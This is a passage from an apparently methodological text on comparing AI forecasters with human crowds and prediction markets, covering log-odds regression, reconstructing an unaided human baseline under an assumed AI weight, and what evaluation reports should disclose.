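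Researchers can also use prices from before bots entered. Language models had little or no influence on prices before late 2022, but a current model may have learned the outcomes of those markets in training. Researchers can instead use current markets, whose outcomes are not yet known, and take the last price in each before the first known bot traded. But bots often trade soon after a market opens, so that price may reflect only a few people's opinions, and undeclared bots may have traded earlier.

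### Does the AI add information to the crowd?

Researchers can check whether an AI's forecasts contain information that the crowd's don't, without knowing how much the crowd used AI, by regressing outcomes on the log-odds of both forecasts. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, 1.1 at 75% and 2.2 at 90%. A move from 98% to 99% is larger on this scale than a move from 50% to 60%, which makes sense because the first move halves the chance of being wrong.

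The regression is

log-odds of the event = k + β × (crowd's log-odds) + γ × (AI's log-odds)

The data determine k, β and γ. If the crowd is well calibrated and its forecast reflects all the information in the AI's, k should be about 0, β about 1 and γ about 0. If γ is clearly above zero, the AI forecast adds information. For example, with k = 0, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.4, a crowd forecast of 60% and an AI forecast of 80% combine to give 71%.

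It is best to fit the coefficients on earlier questions and test the combined forecast on later ones, to check that the result holds on new questions. Several forecasts about the same event aren't independent evidence. If the AI nearly always agrees with the crowd, the regression can't separate their contributions, so the estimate of γ will be very uncertain.

A useful AI can have a small γ if the crowd has already drawn on its forecasts. Suppose the best possible combination gives unaided people a weight of 0.6 and the AI 0.4, and a crowd with access to the AI already combines them in those proportions. The regression will then give the crowd a coefficient of 1 and the AI 0, because the crowd's forecast already contains everything useful in the AI's. If the crowd has relied too heavily on the AI and given it a weight of 0.6, γ falls to −0.5. A negative coefficient can also arise when the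 AI and the crowd make the same mistakes for other reasons, so it doesn't prove overreliance.

*Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026) applies a closely related test to Italian football, using a statistical model instead of a language model. It combines the model's forecast with the bookmakers' final odds on a logarithmic scale, with weights that sum to one. Over 2,660 matches, the combination scored the same as the odds alone to four decimal places, so the model contributed almost nothing. The paper recommends reporting the fitted weight as the main result. This makes sense for AI forecasters too, because matching the market doesn't show that they add anything to it.

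The evidence on language models is mixed. In *AIA Forecaster*, the best combination gave Bridgewater's system about a third of the weight and improved on the market price. (That regression used probabilities instead of log-odds, but it has the same purpose.) *ForecastGym* (2026) found no such improvement for the average forecast of four language models:

| Final forecasts in *ForecastGym* | Brier score (lower is better) |
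|---|---|
| Average of four models | 0.219 |
| Half models, half market | 0.189 |
| One fifth models, four fifths market | 0.179 |
| Market alone | 0.176 |

*ForecastGym* tested only these two combinations, but a smaller weight probably wouldn't have helped either. Applying the mixing formula to the scores gives a mean squared difference of about 0.034 between the models' average forecast and the market. The models' average forecast scored 0.043 worse than the market, which is more than mixing could gain from their disagreement. We can't tell from these scores whether the models had less information than human traders or whether AI traders had already moved the price to reflect the models' information.

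### Estimating the unaided baseline

If researchers are willing to assume an AI weight, they can work backwards from the crowd's forecasts to what people would have forecast without AI. Let b be the crowd's forecast and a the AI's. Under the mixing formula's assumption of a constant weight w, the unaided forecast is

h = (b − wa)/(1 − w)

For example, if the crowd says 55%, the AI says 70% and w is 0.5, unaided people would have said 40%.

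The researchers don't need to reconstruct every forecast if they have the AI's Brier score A, the crowd's Brier score B, and G, the mean of (a − b)². The crowd has already moved part of the way to the AI, so the gap between them is only (1 − w) times the original gap. The mean squared gap D in the mixing formula is therefore G/(1 − w)². Substituting this and solving for the unaided score H gives

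H = [B − wA + wG/(1 − w)]/(1 − w)

With A = 0.10, B = 0.085, G = 0.005 and w = 0.5, this is (0.085 − 0.050 + 0.005)/0.5 = 0.08, which is correct when unaided people score 0.08, the AI scores 0.10 and D is 0.02.

In practice, nobody knows w, so the researchers should show the result for a range of values of w. The table does this with the same three scores.

| Assumed AI weight (w) | Estimated unaided score (H) | AI compared with unaided people |
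|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.085 | 0.015 worse |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.017 worse |
| 0.5 | 0.080 | 0.020 worse |
| 0.7 | 0.089 | 0.011 worse |
| 0.75 | 0.100 | Equal |
| 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.025 better |

The estimate hardly changes for weights up to about 0.6, then rises quickly. Above 0.75, the conclusion reverses and the AI is ahead of unaided people. So a reader who thinks the crowd took at most half of its forecast from the AI can be fairly confident that the AI is behind.

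There is also a limit to how far behind it can be. When A − B is larger than G, as it is here, the AI's deficit against unaided people is at most

(A − B + G)²/(4G)

whatever the weight. In this example the maximum is 0.020, which occurs at w = 0.5. If the AI is behind the crowd by less than G, its deficit against unaided people can't be larger than the measured one.

Applying the formula to Bridgewater's test on past markets shows that a smaller weight can sometimes reverse the conclusion. The system scored 0.126 and the market 0.111, and the improvement from combining them implies that G was about 0.045. If AIs with the same forecasts as the system had made up 10% of the price, the market would have scored about 0.115 without them. At 20% it would have scored 0.121, and at 25% no better than the system. A weight of 25% is unlikely for spring 2025, but it may be harder to rule out if researchers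 repeat the test on 2026 prices.

The forecasts can rule out some values of w, the weight people give the AI's forecast. If the crowd forecasts 40% and the AI forecasts 80%, w can't be more than 0.5 on that question, because a larger weight would make the crowd's unaided forecast negative. But people don't give AI exactly the same weight on every question, so one impossible forecast isn't enough to reject a proposed weight. If a weight produces many impossible forecasts, it is probably too high.

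High weights also magnify small errors in the data. An error of 0.001 in G changes the estimate by 0.002 at w = 0.5, but by 0.02 at w = 0.8. Researchers should choose a plausible range for w before they calculate H, preferably based on logs or an experiment, and report the statistical uncertainty at each value. The method doesn't work well if people mainly used AI to find facts, if they used a different AI from the one being tested, or if the baseline is a median.

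### What researchers should disclose

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state how many people were in the human baseline, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them and what resources they could use. It also asks for any differences between the human test and the AI's. Those requirements suit forecasting too, but a forecasting report also needs details about timing and visible forecasts. It should state:

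- how many people forecast each question, and how the researchers selected them
- whether people could use AI, which tools the rule covered, and how the researchers enforced it
- how many people used AI, whether for facts or for a probability, and how the researchers know
- when each person and each AI made their forecasts
- the names and versions of the AI being tested and of any AI that people used
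- which prices, crowd forecasts and AI forecasts each side could see, and when
- whether the crowd forecast includes bots, or whether bots could trade in the market
- the registered analysis and equivalence margin, with any later changes
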